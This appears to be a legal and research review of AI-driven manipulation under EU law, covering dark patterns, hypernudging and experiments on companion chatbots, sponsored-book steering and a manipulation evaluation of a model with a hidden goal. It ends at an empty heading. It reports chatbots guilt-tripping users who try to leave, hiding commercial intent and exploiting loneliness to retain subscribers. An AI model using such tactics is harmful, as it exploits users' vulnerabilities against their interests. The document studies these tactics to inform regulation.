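# AI-driven manipulation of users under consumer protection and EU digital law

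## What counts as AI-driven manipulation, and which laws apply

AI-driven manipulation is influence on a person's choices that an AI system generates, selects or times, and that works by deceiving the person, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. It can occur in online shops, social networks, games and chatbots. The European Union has no single law on the subject, so whether a practice is lawful depends on several laws written for different purposes. These are consumer law (which governs how businesses treat their customers), data protection law, rules for online platforms and, since 2024, a law on AI itself. Two further laws are still proposals.

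Much of the vocabulary for AI-driven manipulation comes from older work on dark patterns, meaning designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a fake countdown timer on a booking site. Car and Cassetti (2025), in *Regulating dark patterns in the EU*, found no common definition of dark patterns in EU law, only several descriptions that all involve a manipulative or deceptive practice and a bad outcome for the user. Whether a design fits these descriptions therefore depends largely on what "manipulative" means.

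### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion offers someone reasons and lets them judge for themselves. For example, a shop assistant truthfully tells a customer who cycles to work that the more expensive of two coats is waterproof, and she buys it. Deception works through a false belief, as when the assistant says the coat is the last in her size but six more hang in the stockroom. Coercion changes a person's options and leaves her beliefs alone. If a garage refuses to return a car until its owner pays for repairs she never ordered, it coerces her without misleading her.

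Manipulation is harder to define, because the manipulator may say nothing false and remove no options. Suppose a funeral director senses that a widower feels guilty about his wife's last months. When the widower looks at the plain coffin, the director remarks that most families like to show how much they cared. The remark may be true, and the plain coffin is still for sale. But the director is using the widower's guilt to sell the expensive one, and that guilt has nothing to do with the merits of coffins. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden from its target. This example suggests that it does not, because the widower may see exactly what the director is doing and still find it hard to choose the plain coffin.

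Most of the commercial argument is about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Car and Cassetti report the legal scholar Martin Brenncke's view that dark patterns are hard to regulate because they fall between legitimate persuasion and illegal coercion or manipulation. They also report that industry groups want lawmakers to distinguish deceptive practices from legitimate persuasion online, to avoid endangering innovation. The groups have a point, since an advertisement that makes a beach look heavenly also appeals to feeling, and few people would call it manipulative. One rough test is whether the influence would still work on someone who had time to think and saw clearly how it worked. The test is only rough because advertising still sways plenty of people who know how it works.

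EU lawmakers tend to name deception and manipulation together. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, includes a ban that covers both, and a proposed consumer law would prohibit online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The term AI-driven manipulation likewise covers both, but not outright coercion, although consumer law also deals with coercion.

### What the AI system does

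An AI system can generate the manipulative content. A trader might ask a language model for fifty versions of a cancellation page, try them all, and keep the one that loses the fewest subscribers. Terryn and Martos Marquez give milder examples in *AI and Consumer Protection*, such as algorithms that determine the colour of a "buy" button or the position of a default payment method. The result is still a text or a screen that an investigator can examine.

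A system can also choose who sees ordinary content and when. For example, it might identify people who are running short of money and show them a loan advertisement three days before payday, even though a human copywriter wrote the advertisement years ago. This depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behaviour. Terryn and Martos Marquez describe how traders use clustering techniques to sort consumers into categories and then vary the offers, layout or price for each category. In the extreme case, a system estimates a consumer's reserve price, the most that the person is able or willing to pay, and quotes that price. Consumers often do not know about this tailoring. A screenshot of the loan advertisement would not reveal a problem, because the problem might lie in how the advertisement was matched to the person who saw it.

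Finally, the system can be the conversational partner. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend, which has recorded that a child felt lonely the day before. Its next messages say that it missed the child and is available at any time. The concern is the cumulative effect of weeks or months of such messages, even if no single one looks harmful. Roeingh also points out that the way developers train and reinforce language models can produce empathic and agreeable behaviour without anyone having decided on it. Evidence is also harder to collect, because each conversation happens once, with one person, whereas an investigator can open a web page and see roughly what customers saw.

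### The companion chatbot case

One product can fill all of these roles at once. In a hypothetical case, a woman pays a monthly subscription for a companion chatbot, which has learned from past chats that she is lonely late at night. At 11:30 one night, she types that she wants to cancel. The chatbot replies that it will miss her and offers a discount that expires in ten minutes.

A system that the company trained to retain subscribers generated that reply; no person wrote it. Such training could work roughly as follows. The system produces many replies to people who want to leave, and the company records which of those people are still paying a month later. Training then makes replies resembling the ones that kept a subscriber more likely, and the cycle repeats. After enough conversations, the model produces whatever has worked on similar users, even if no employee ever thought of loneliness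 as a selling point or typed the word "miss". The engineers can state what they rewarded but may be unable to explain why the model produced a particular sentence at a particular time.

The reply combines several kinds of influence. Offering a real discount is persuasion, because it gives her a reason to stay. If the same discount will be available tomorrow, the ten-minute limit is deceptive. The line about missing her may also deceive her if it leads her to believe the system has a feeling it does not have. But if she knows she is talking to software and is moved anyway, the line is closer to the funeral director's remark. Nobody is coercing her as long as she can still cancel. The legal answers can depend on details not yet given, such as whether the deadline is genuine, how old she is, and whether she would have left without the message.

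### Directives, regulations, general clauses and blacklists

Terryn and Martos Marquez trace how European consumer law came to centre on a rational consumer who chooses according to her own preferences. The law therefore treats the trader's greater knowledge as the chief obstacle to a good bargain, and information as the chief remedy. Terryn and Martos Marquez argue that this approach cannot cope with AI, and the invented case partly supports them. The woman already knows the price and knows that she is talking to a chatbot. A notice that the company trained the system to keep her subscribed might help a little, but it would not make her less lonely.

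EU legislation comes in two main forms. A directive requires each member state to achieve a certain result through its own national law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law on how traders treat consumers, is a directive, so a French consumer relies on the French Consumer Code and a German consumer on the German Act against Unfair Competition. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states. The AI Act is a regulation, and so are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries and platforms.

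Early consumer directives mostly set minimum standards, and countries could add stricter rules. The UCPD is a maximum harmonisation directive, so countries may generally offer neither less protection than it requires nor more. They have still interpreted it differently, which is one reason the European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD and turn its substance into a regulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives more weight to another reason, which is that the Commission wants to investigate and fine some traders itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly, as those in a regulation do.

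A law can prohibit practices through a general clause, a blacklist or both. A general clause is a broad standard, such as a ban on unfair commercial practices, that an authority or court has to apply to the facts of each case. A blacklist names particular practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, without proof of their effect. The UCPD has both. Its blacklist, in Annex I, forbids traders, for example, to describe a product as free when the consumer has to pay more than the unavoidable cost of responding and of collection or delivery.

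A general clause can cover practices that nobody foresaw, but someone has to argue and prove the case. A blacklist gives a quick answer, but only for practices lawmakers already knew about, so it becomes outdated as technology changes. Car and Cassetti note that Annex I covers a limited number of dark patterns and that its prohibitions do not address digital interfaces. Only the EU legislature can currently amend that list, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would let the Commission add or change blacklisted interface designs. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this and would extend the power to the whole blacklist, since the DFA would also govern offline trade.

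### The laws in December 2026

The other proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, has the stated aim of protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems. The table lists it alongside the DFA and the four laws already in force.

| Law | What it protects | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD | Consumers' economic decisions | Traders dealing with EU consumers, wherever based | National consumer authorities and courts | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | In force since 2005 |
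| GDPR | People's personal data and their rights over it | Organisations that decide on or carry out the use of personal data | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since 2018 |
| DSA | Users of online services and their rights | Online intermediaries, with more duties for platforms and most for the largest | Commission for the largest platforms and search engines; mainly national coordinators for others | 6% of worldwide turnover | Applies in full since 2024 |
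| AI Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly companies that develop or use AI systems | National authorities and, for some matters, the Commission's AI Office | For banned practices, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since 2024; first bans apply since February 2025 |
| DFA | Consumers' economic decisions, with added rules for digital trade | Traders, online and offline | National authorities; Commission in some EU-wide cases | 6% of worldwide turnover in Commission cases; national ceilings as under the UCPD | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
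| KIDS Act | Minors online | Social networks, video-sharing services, games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots | DSA authorities for platforms; AI Act authorities for chatbots | 6% of worldwide turnover | Proposed 17 September 2026 |

When authorities in several countries act together against one trader, EU law requires each country's maximum fine under the UCPD to be at least 4% of the trader's turnover, or at least €2 million if the turnover cannot be established. Countries may set a higher maximum, which is why the column of maximum fines lists "at least 4%".

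The maximum fine depends more on which turnover is counted than on the percentage. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which €500 million comes from the countries where the infringement took place, a 4% ceiling under the UCPD is €20 million, because it applies only to turnover in those countries. The DSA and AI Act ceilings apply to worldwide turnover, and would be €600 million under the DSA and €700 million for a practice banned by the AI Act. Actual fines can be far lower, but the gap between the ceilings helps explain why the Commission's wish to fine traders under consumer law attracts attention.

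Neither proposal binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to a text, and they can change it heavily. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports penalties of up to 6% of global annual revenue under the KIDS Act. Euractiv's *Von der Leyen prévoit des amendes pour les entreprises de la tech*, based on a leaked draft, includes chatbot providers among the companies that would face fines on that scale.

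The rows of the table overlap. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the same product or design feature may fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and possibly consumer law, which makes coordination between authorities more important. The companion chatbot could easily fall under several laws, because one short exchange involves a paid subscription, personal data about the woman's moods and an AI system. Car and Cassetti cite the legal scholar Inge Graef's warning that such fragmentation could lead to inconsistent rules on dark patterns and therefore too little enforcement.

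## Dark patterns and adaptive persuasion in the research literature

Dark-pattern research studies how the design of a website or app leads people to buy, subscribe or share data without meaning to. Early work examined screens that looked the same to every visitor, and later work added AI, mainly chatbots. Meanwhile, legal scholars and philosophers were writing about influence that firms tailor to individuals, focusing less on interface elements such as buttons and banners.

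### From a list of tricks to a shared vocabulary

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and set up a website to collect examples. He meant interfaces carefully crafted to trick users, as opposed to ones that are merely bad. His list eventually reached twelve types. For example, a "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like some subscriptions, and "sneak into basket" adds an item the shopper never chose.

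Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, found the list hard to use for research because it mixed settings, methods and outcomes. Two researchers spent two months gathering examples, mostly from social media and designers' blogs. The team then grouped the resulting 118 by what the designer seemed to be trying to do, and arrived at five strategies:

- Nagging keeps interrupting the user with a request.
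- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be.
- Sneaking hides or delays information that the user would want.
- Interface interference makes some actions easier to see or choose than others.
- Forced action makes users do one thing before they can do another.

In one example of nagging, Uber used its app to urge drivers who tried to stop for the day to keep driving until they reached an arbitrary earnings goal.

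Most of these examples came from people who were already complaining about them, so the examples could not show how common dark patterns were. To measure this, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, built a program that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. It behaved roughly like a customer, opening product pages, adding items to the basket and going to the checkout, and saved the text it found. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns. This worked because sites tend to use similar words for the same trick. For instance, many confirmshaming messages, which try to shame people out of declining an offer, begin with "No thanks".

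Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited. Popular sites were more likely to have them. The true figure must be higher, because the program checked only a sample of each site's product pages and read only text, so it would have missed patterns that work through colour or layout. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, which suggests that many shops had not invented their own.

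By 2022 there were many lists of dark patterns. Regulators had started writing their own, sometimes with new names for patterns that researchers already knew. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges ten taxonomies, with a total of 245 entries, into an ontology, a structured vocabulary that also records how the terms relate to one another. It contains 65 patterns on three levels: high-level patterns are general strategies such as obstruction, meso-level patterns are particular ways of pursuing those strategies, and low-level patterns are specific enough for a person or a program to detect.

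### Defining a pattern by what is on the screen

At the lowest level, a definition usually ties the pattern to something visible. In the 2024 ontology, a countdown timer is a clock that shows an offer running out, although the clock is fake, disappears or resets itself. False hierarchy makes one option more prominent than others that should rank equally with it. The 2018 study describes a software installer that offered "express" and "custom" installation. The custom option worked, but its grey text made it look unavailable. Preselection, in the same study, is an option that the designer has selected before the user does anything.

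An investigator can check all of these without knowing anything about the customer or the designer's intent. To check the timer, she waits for it to run out and sees whether it restarts.

Personalisation does not fit this method so well. The ontology includes it as a meso-level pattern, in which a service uses personal data to shape what users see, in ways that manipulate their goals and hide alternatives. But the overview of the ontology lists no low-level pattern beneath it, so a reader learns what is wrong with personalisation and not what to look for. (The separate list of definitions does put confirmshaming there. This is odd, since visitors to a website usually all get the same shaming message.)

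Automatic tools miss many types of dark pattern, even on ordinary screens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, listed 68 types and found that eight detection tools could together identify 31 of them.

### Four theories of adaptive influence

The legal and philosophical work starts from what a firm knows about a person. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit consumers' cognitive limitations, for example by charging $9.99, which people see as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014) argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* that the idea was incomplete, because firms now study consumers closely, personalise what they see, can reach them at any hour, and can "uncover and even trigger consumer frailty at an individual level". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Digital Advertising a New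 Form of Market Manipulation?* defines market manipulation more briefly as "nudging for profit".

On Calo's account, a delivery company engages in digital market manipulation if it notices that a customer abandons her diet after late shifts and sends her a burger coupon at midnight. This is true even if the company does it only once and she knows exactly why she got the coupon.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudging based on Big Data. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein originally defined it, steers people's choices in a predictable way without removing any options. In *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, Jakubek (2026) notes that hypernudging still has no uniform definition, but sets out nine criteria proposed by Viktorija Morozovaite. Five come from the ordinary nudge. The other four require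 that the influence is personalised, changes in response to what the person does, relies on predictions from personal data, and reaches the person through a digital interface. A single coupon would not be a hypernudge, because it does not change in response to what the person does. Stuart Mills places most emphasis on the constant loop in which the system predicts, observes and predicts again.

None of those four added criteria requires a profit or a loss. A running app that keeps rewording its reminders until its user runs more often could be hypernudging him, even if he is happy with the result. Calo's theory would barely apply to that app unless someone was making money from the user's weaknesses.

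Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, and online manipulation as the use of information technology to exert that influence by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Bribes, threats and new evidence are not manipulation under this definition because the other person can see them, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss recent scholarship. The definition covers politics as well as shopping. A campaign that secretly picks out the most anxious voters and sends them one frightening message manipulates them, although it is selling nothing and never adjusts the message. The definition does not cover the midnight coupon if the customer understands why she received it, or the funeral director's remark if the widower sees through it, although the remark still looks like manipulation.

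Digital vulnerability, a concept developed by Natali Helberger and colleagues, describes a condition people are in, whereas the other three concepts describe things done to them. On this view, a digital environment can make almost anyone vulnerable, not only groups such as children or the very old. Jakubek draws on this work to make the point that whoever designs such an environment can create weaknesses as well as find them. If a shop has recorded which of its customers spend more when they are upset, those customers are already vulnerable in this sense, but the other three concepts would apply only once the shop used the record.

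These ideas are harder to apply than a taxonomy because a screenshot cannot show what a company predicted about a customer, or whether she noticed. This difficulty may partly explain why dark-pattern researchers have made limited use of theory. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) reviewed 51 papers on dark patterns and found that only about half referred to any theory, most often nudge theory, according to the summary in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026).

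### Robots, voice assistants and chatbots

As early as 2014, Saul Greenberg and colleagues described dark patterns beyond the screen, in devices that respond to where people are. One was the "captive audience" pattern, which inserts advertising into someone's everyday activities. Researchers studying social robots added cuteness, because an appealing robot may win more trust than it deserves. The 2024 ontology includes cuteness as a low-level pattern. Like on-screen patterns, cuteness is a visible feature, but it belongs to a physical object.

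The characteristics used in the shopping-site study were harder to apply to conversation. For *Listening to the Voices* (2024), Mildner, Bartl and colleagues interviewed 27 researchers, practitioners and regular users about chatbots and voice assistants. They based part of the interview on five of those characteristics, which cover whether a design is asymmetric, covert, deceptive or restrictive, and whether it hides information. They had to adapt the questions, partly because the originals were not written for conversation. A cookie banner is asymmetric if "accept" is a bright button and "reject" is a faint link. A voice assistant has no buttons, and people often do not know what they can ask it for, so it is much harder to tell when it has hidden an option from them.

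In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) studied any software that addresses people as if it were a person, including ordinary phone notifications. They surveyed 80 smartphone users about messages they had disliked, then studied 11 of those users through a week of logged notifications, interviews and workshops. They identified four manipulative tactics: playing on the user's emotions, being pushy, "mothering" the user like a worried parent, and being passive-aggressive. Because the researchers asked a small group about bad experiences, the study cannot show how common or effective these tactics are. It does show that they require very little technology, since a scripted notification reading "I miss you" is enough.

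Language models can write such messages for individual users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026) reviews 28 studies on generative AI and dark patterns, and contrasts fixed screens with systems that compose and personalise a dialogue as it goes along. Both the taxonomies and the theories apply to these systems, since a chatbot can use a known dark pattern and adapt it to the user.

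Several of the reviewed studies describe manipulation that no designer intended. A model may have learned it from manipulative text in its training data or from training that rewarded engagement. In Krauß et al. (2025), language models built websites from neutral prompts. Every site contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as a hard-to-find opt-out, and the models gave no warning. A small trader could therefore publish a dark pattern without requesting or noticing it.

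### Confirmshaming, written afresh for each user

The recipe site Delish once asked visitors to sign up for its newsletter and labelled the refusal button "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight". Gray and colleagues included this example in their 2018 collection. Every visitor saw the same words, and a program searching for "No thanks" would have found them.

Now suppose a recipe app replaces the button with an assistant that writes its own reply whenever someone turns down the paid plan. One user has mentioned that he cooks for his father, who is recovering from a stroke. When he declines, the assistant replies that this is fine and that it hopes his father won't miss the low-salt recipes. Another user, who has never mentioned her family, gets a joke about takeaways.

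The reply to the man is still confirmshaming by the ontology's definition, which covers any use of shame or guilt to frame a choice to opt in or out and does not mention a button. But the old ways of finding the pattern no longer work well. The replies share no wording, so software that groups similar phrases may miss the connection. An investigator who opens a test account has no sick father on record and will probably see something harmless. She would need conversations from many real users, or access to the assistant's instructions and to what its developers rewarded in training.

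The new version may also be more powerful because it uses something this man really feels guilty about, though we would need experiments to know whether it works better in practice. If he hesitates, the assistant can make a different remark, and the company can train it on whatever has kept similar customers paying.

At that point the exchange looks like a hypernudge. It is also digital market manipulation, because the app profits from a personal weakness. Susser and colleagues would first ask whether the man realized the remark was meant to influence him. For Helberger and colleagues, the problem started when the app stored what he had told it about the stroke.

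### How far the term should stretch

Whether the recipe assistant counts as a dark pattern depends on how broadly researchers use the term, and they disagree even about the name. Brignull himself now prefers "deceptive design", and *Theorizing Deception* explains that many have dropped "dark" because it links darkness with badness and is also a word for skin tone. Alberts and colleagues think "deceptive" is misleading too, since many of the tactics they study deceive nobody. The remark about the low-salt recipes, for example, might be sincere and still work by making the user feel guilty. Gray and colleagues kept "dark patterns" in 2024, partly because the term already appears in legislation.

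Definitions of dark patterns vary. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers on the subject. As Alberts and colleagues summarise the review, some definitions are based on features of the interface, others on how the influence works or the harm it does, and no element is common to all of them.

The case for a wide term is mostly practical. Researchers who invent a new vocabulary for every technology repeat one another's work, and regulators may miss that a decision about one product applies to another. The high-level patterns in the 2024 ontology are meant to apply to any technology, including voice and virtual reality. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) defines a dark pattern as the lack of a function that products of the same kind normally have, where the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. This definition does not depend on screens. People normally expect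 to be able to cancel a subscription, so a chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone tries to cancel fails them in much the same way as a website with a hidden cancel button.

The term "deceptive patterns" risks becoming too broad. Baroni and colleagues apply it to both digital and physical objects, including a park bench with a metal bar that stops people from lying down. The bar may well be cruel, but it doesn't deceive anyone and has little in common with a fake countdown timer.

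Classifying designs by intention causes a different problem. Baroni and colleagues use intention to separate deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", designs that fail through ignorance or inexperience. If a model learned to make guilt-inducing remarks without anyone planning it, those remarks would count as an anti-pattern, alongside badly labelled links. That seems wrong when the company profits from them. The 2024 ontology avoids this problem by defining dark patterns without reference to the designer's intent.

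Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, argues that dark patterns are only a subset of deceptive design. He worries about algorithms that steer people from beneath the interface, which rules about interfaces do not cover. Calling such an algorithm a dark pattern could give the impression that existing rules on dark patterns already cover it. Leiser's own usage is not entirely settled, since his earlier work with Cristiana Santos sorted designs into dark, darker and "darkest" patterns, and the darkest were those built into the system's architecture.

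Recommender systems, which choose what to show each person next, are the hardest case. Every feed has to put something first, and Jakubek points out that no online environment can be designed without steering people to some extent. The test in *Beyond Dark Patterns* is difficult to apply here because nobody has agreed on what a standard ranking would be. Auto-play is in the 2024 ontology and anyone can see it happening, but manipulation in the choice of the next video is harder to detect. A feed that has learned to show a gambler betting clips after he has lost money may look just like the feed of someone who enjoys sport.

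Extending the term "dark pattern" to conversation makes sense where a tactic recurs and a person could learn to recognise it, such as making users feel guilty when they refuse something. The term is less useful for the ranking behind a feed. The gambler's feed is wrong because of how it uses his losses, and Calo's theory describes that better than any catalogue of designs.

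## What experiments show about manipulation by AI systems

Many laws on manipulation depend on a practice's effects. Under the UCPD's general clause, for example, an authority must show, among other things, that a practice distorts or is likely to distort a transactional decision, meaning a consumer's decision whether and how to buy, pay, keep, cancel or use a legal right. That requires some idea of what consumers would have done without the practice. An experiment can provide this by randomly assigning people to the practice or to an alternative and comparing the two groups. The result depends on the alternative chosen, since a practice is more likely to outperform no message at all than a good advertisement.

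### Counting manipulative designs

The older evidence consists largely of counts of dark patterns. Mystery shoppers for the European Commission's 2022 *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* found at least one on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Hidden information and false hierarchy were the most common, followed by preselection, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration. Mathur and colleagues' figure was only 11%, probably in part because they included thousands of less popular sites.

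A count like this helps lawmakers decide whether a problem is common enough to regulate, but it cannot show how many shoppers chose differently because of the designs. The study's subtitle also mentions "manipulative personalisation", yet a single shopper can see each of the five most common patterns for herself.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. They described six dark patterns, including sneaking, flattery and attempts to retain the user, and wrote prompts meant to provoke each one. Language models then produced more prompts in the same style, for a total of 660. The researchers tested 14 models on these prompts and had other models judge the answers. Because the prompts are meant to provoke bad behaviour, the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The test also involved no human users, so it cannot show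 whether the behaviour changes their choices. The 14 models are also long out of date. A test like this is more useful for deciding what a developer could have foreseen.

Krauß and colleagues had language models build websites, which contained deceptive patterns that nobody had asked for. A trader who publishes such a page can hardly say that the risk was unknowable, but the experiment did not test whether the patterns would have deceived any shoppers.

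### Farewells on companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how common a manipulation tactic is and whether it works. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in between 11% and 23% of conversations, so the app could detect that they were about to go.

To see what apps do with that information, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five popular apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the wellness app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies out of 200, so companions built on language models can avoid this behaviour.

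The researchers then built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. When participants said goodbye, they each received one of six fixed replies, one neutral and five manipulative. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After a reply hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who were told "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. All five manipulative replies increased the time people stayed and the number of messages and words they wrote. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold, a ratio that is large partly because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing.

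Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write back to the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, which tested only the "one more thing" reply, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

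For consumer law, this is good evidence that an emotional message can change what people do at the moment they are trying to leave. But leaving a chat is not the same as cancelling a subscription, and nobody in these experiments was paying for anything. In the closest test, the researchers showed 1,137 people an imaginary exchange and asked whether they would consider giving up the app. On a 100-point scale, the average answer was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after one in which the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm. After the "one more thing" reply it was 43, no different from neutral. That reply kept people longest, yet they barely held it against the company, so an authority that waits for complaints could easily miss the tactic.

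### From cancellation rates to subscribers

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot ran the missing test. It sends a plain confirmation to 1,000 subscribers who ask to cancel, and a message saying that the chatbot will miss them to another 1,000, chosen at random. In the first group 80% go through with it, and in the second 74%. The number of extra subscribers retained is

1,000 × (0.80 − 0.74) = 60.

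The message retains 60 extra subscribers per 1,000 who try to cancel. If 50 in every 1,000 subscribers try to cancel in a given month, that is three extra subscribers retained per 1,000. Both figures are correct, and a company defending the practice would presumably quote the smaller one.

Chance also affects the result, especially in small groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to 97 extra subscribers per 1,000. With 200 in each group, roughly the size De Freitas and colleagues used, it would run from 22 fewer to 142 more, so the test would be inconclusive. A company with millions of users can therefore detect effects that outside researchers would miss.

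In the second group 260 subscribers stayed. Assuming the message drove nobody away, about 200 of them would have stayed anyway and about 60 stayed because of the message, but the test doesn't show which ones. For any one of the 260, the chance that the message made the difference is about 23%. An individual subscriber who sued on this evidence would struggle to prove that the message changed her mind, but an authority could still argue that it was likely to change the decisions of consumers in general.

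### Steering a choice of book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment that resembled shopping much more closely. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. They designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants. Someone choosing without any influence would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

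On a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% did. The fairest comparison is between the two chatbots, because only the instruction differed. The instruction to persuade raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points.

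The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly or with warnings. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model played down the alternatives more in this way. Only 22% of participants noticed any steering. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 15% noticed and 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so concealment reduced the chatbot's influence but left much of it intact.

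This bears directly on whether undisclosed commercial steering changes a transactional decision, at least for cheap books. It is less clear whether the steering left people worse off. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would increase this share. They take the result as a sign that the persuaded participants genuinely wanted their books. But it may be that few participants cared much which book they got, since most preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. If so, the same chatbot might be less effective at steering people's choice of mortgage.

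### Whether a warning helps

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether disclosure would reduce the chatbot's influence. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have some effect, because with groups of about 400, the results are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the influence in place.

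Results on other topics are mixed as to whether disclosing an AI's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot argued for British policies on behalf of a campaign. Only the disclosure differed between groups, and disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

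These experiments help show whether a duty to inform is enough. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but not that they know what the system is steering them to do. A shopper may know that an assistant is software and still assume that it acts in her interest.

### Manipulative tactics compared with plain advocacy

A chatbot can persuade people without manipulating them, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The Google DeepMind team tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, but was told not to deceive. Others talked to a model that was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.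 A comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided.

Afterwards, participants could put some of their bonus money behind their choice. The table gives the share who did.

| Decision | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest bonus in chosen strategy | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Donate to a group sharing their view on a policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
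| Pay for a trial of a health supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only the investment result was statistically significant. The supplement experiment, the closest to an ordinary purchase, showed no significant effect. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model less engaging on health, and the cards in that experiment were also unusually persuasive. The investment figure needs care too, because it counts everyone who backed their final strategy, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

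When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the three money decisions. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

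A language model did the counting, so the percentages are less reliable than they appear. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. *DarkBench* also uses models as judges, so its scores warrant similar caution.

Experiments help show when a manipulative technique changes behaviour. They cannot establish the "significant harm" that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires, because researchers are not allowed to inflict such harm on volunteers. Those enforcing the Act will probably always have to infer it from complaints, company records and milder experiments.

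### Open and covert persuasion in politics

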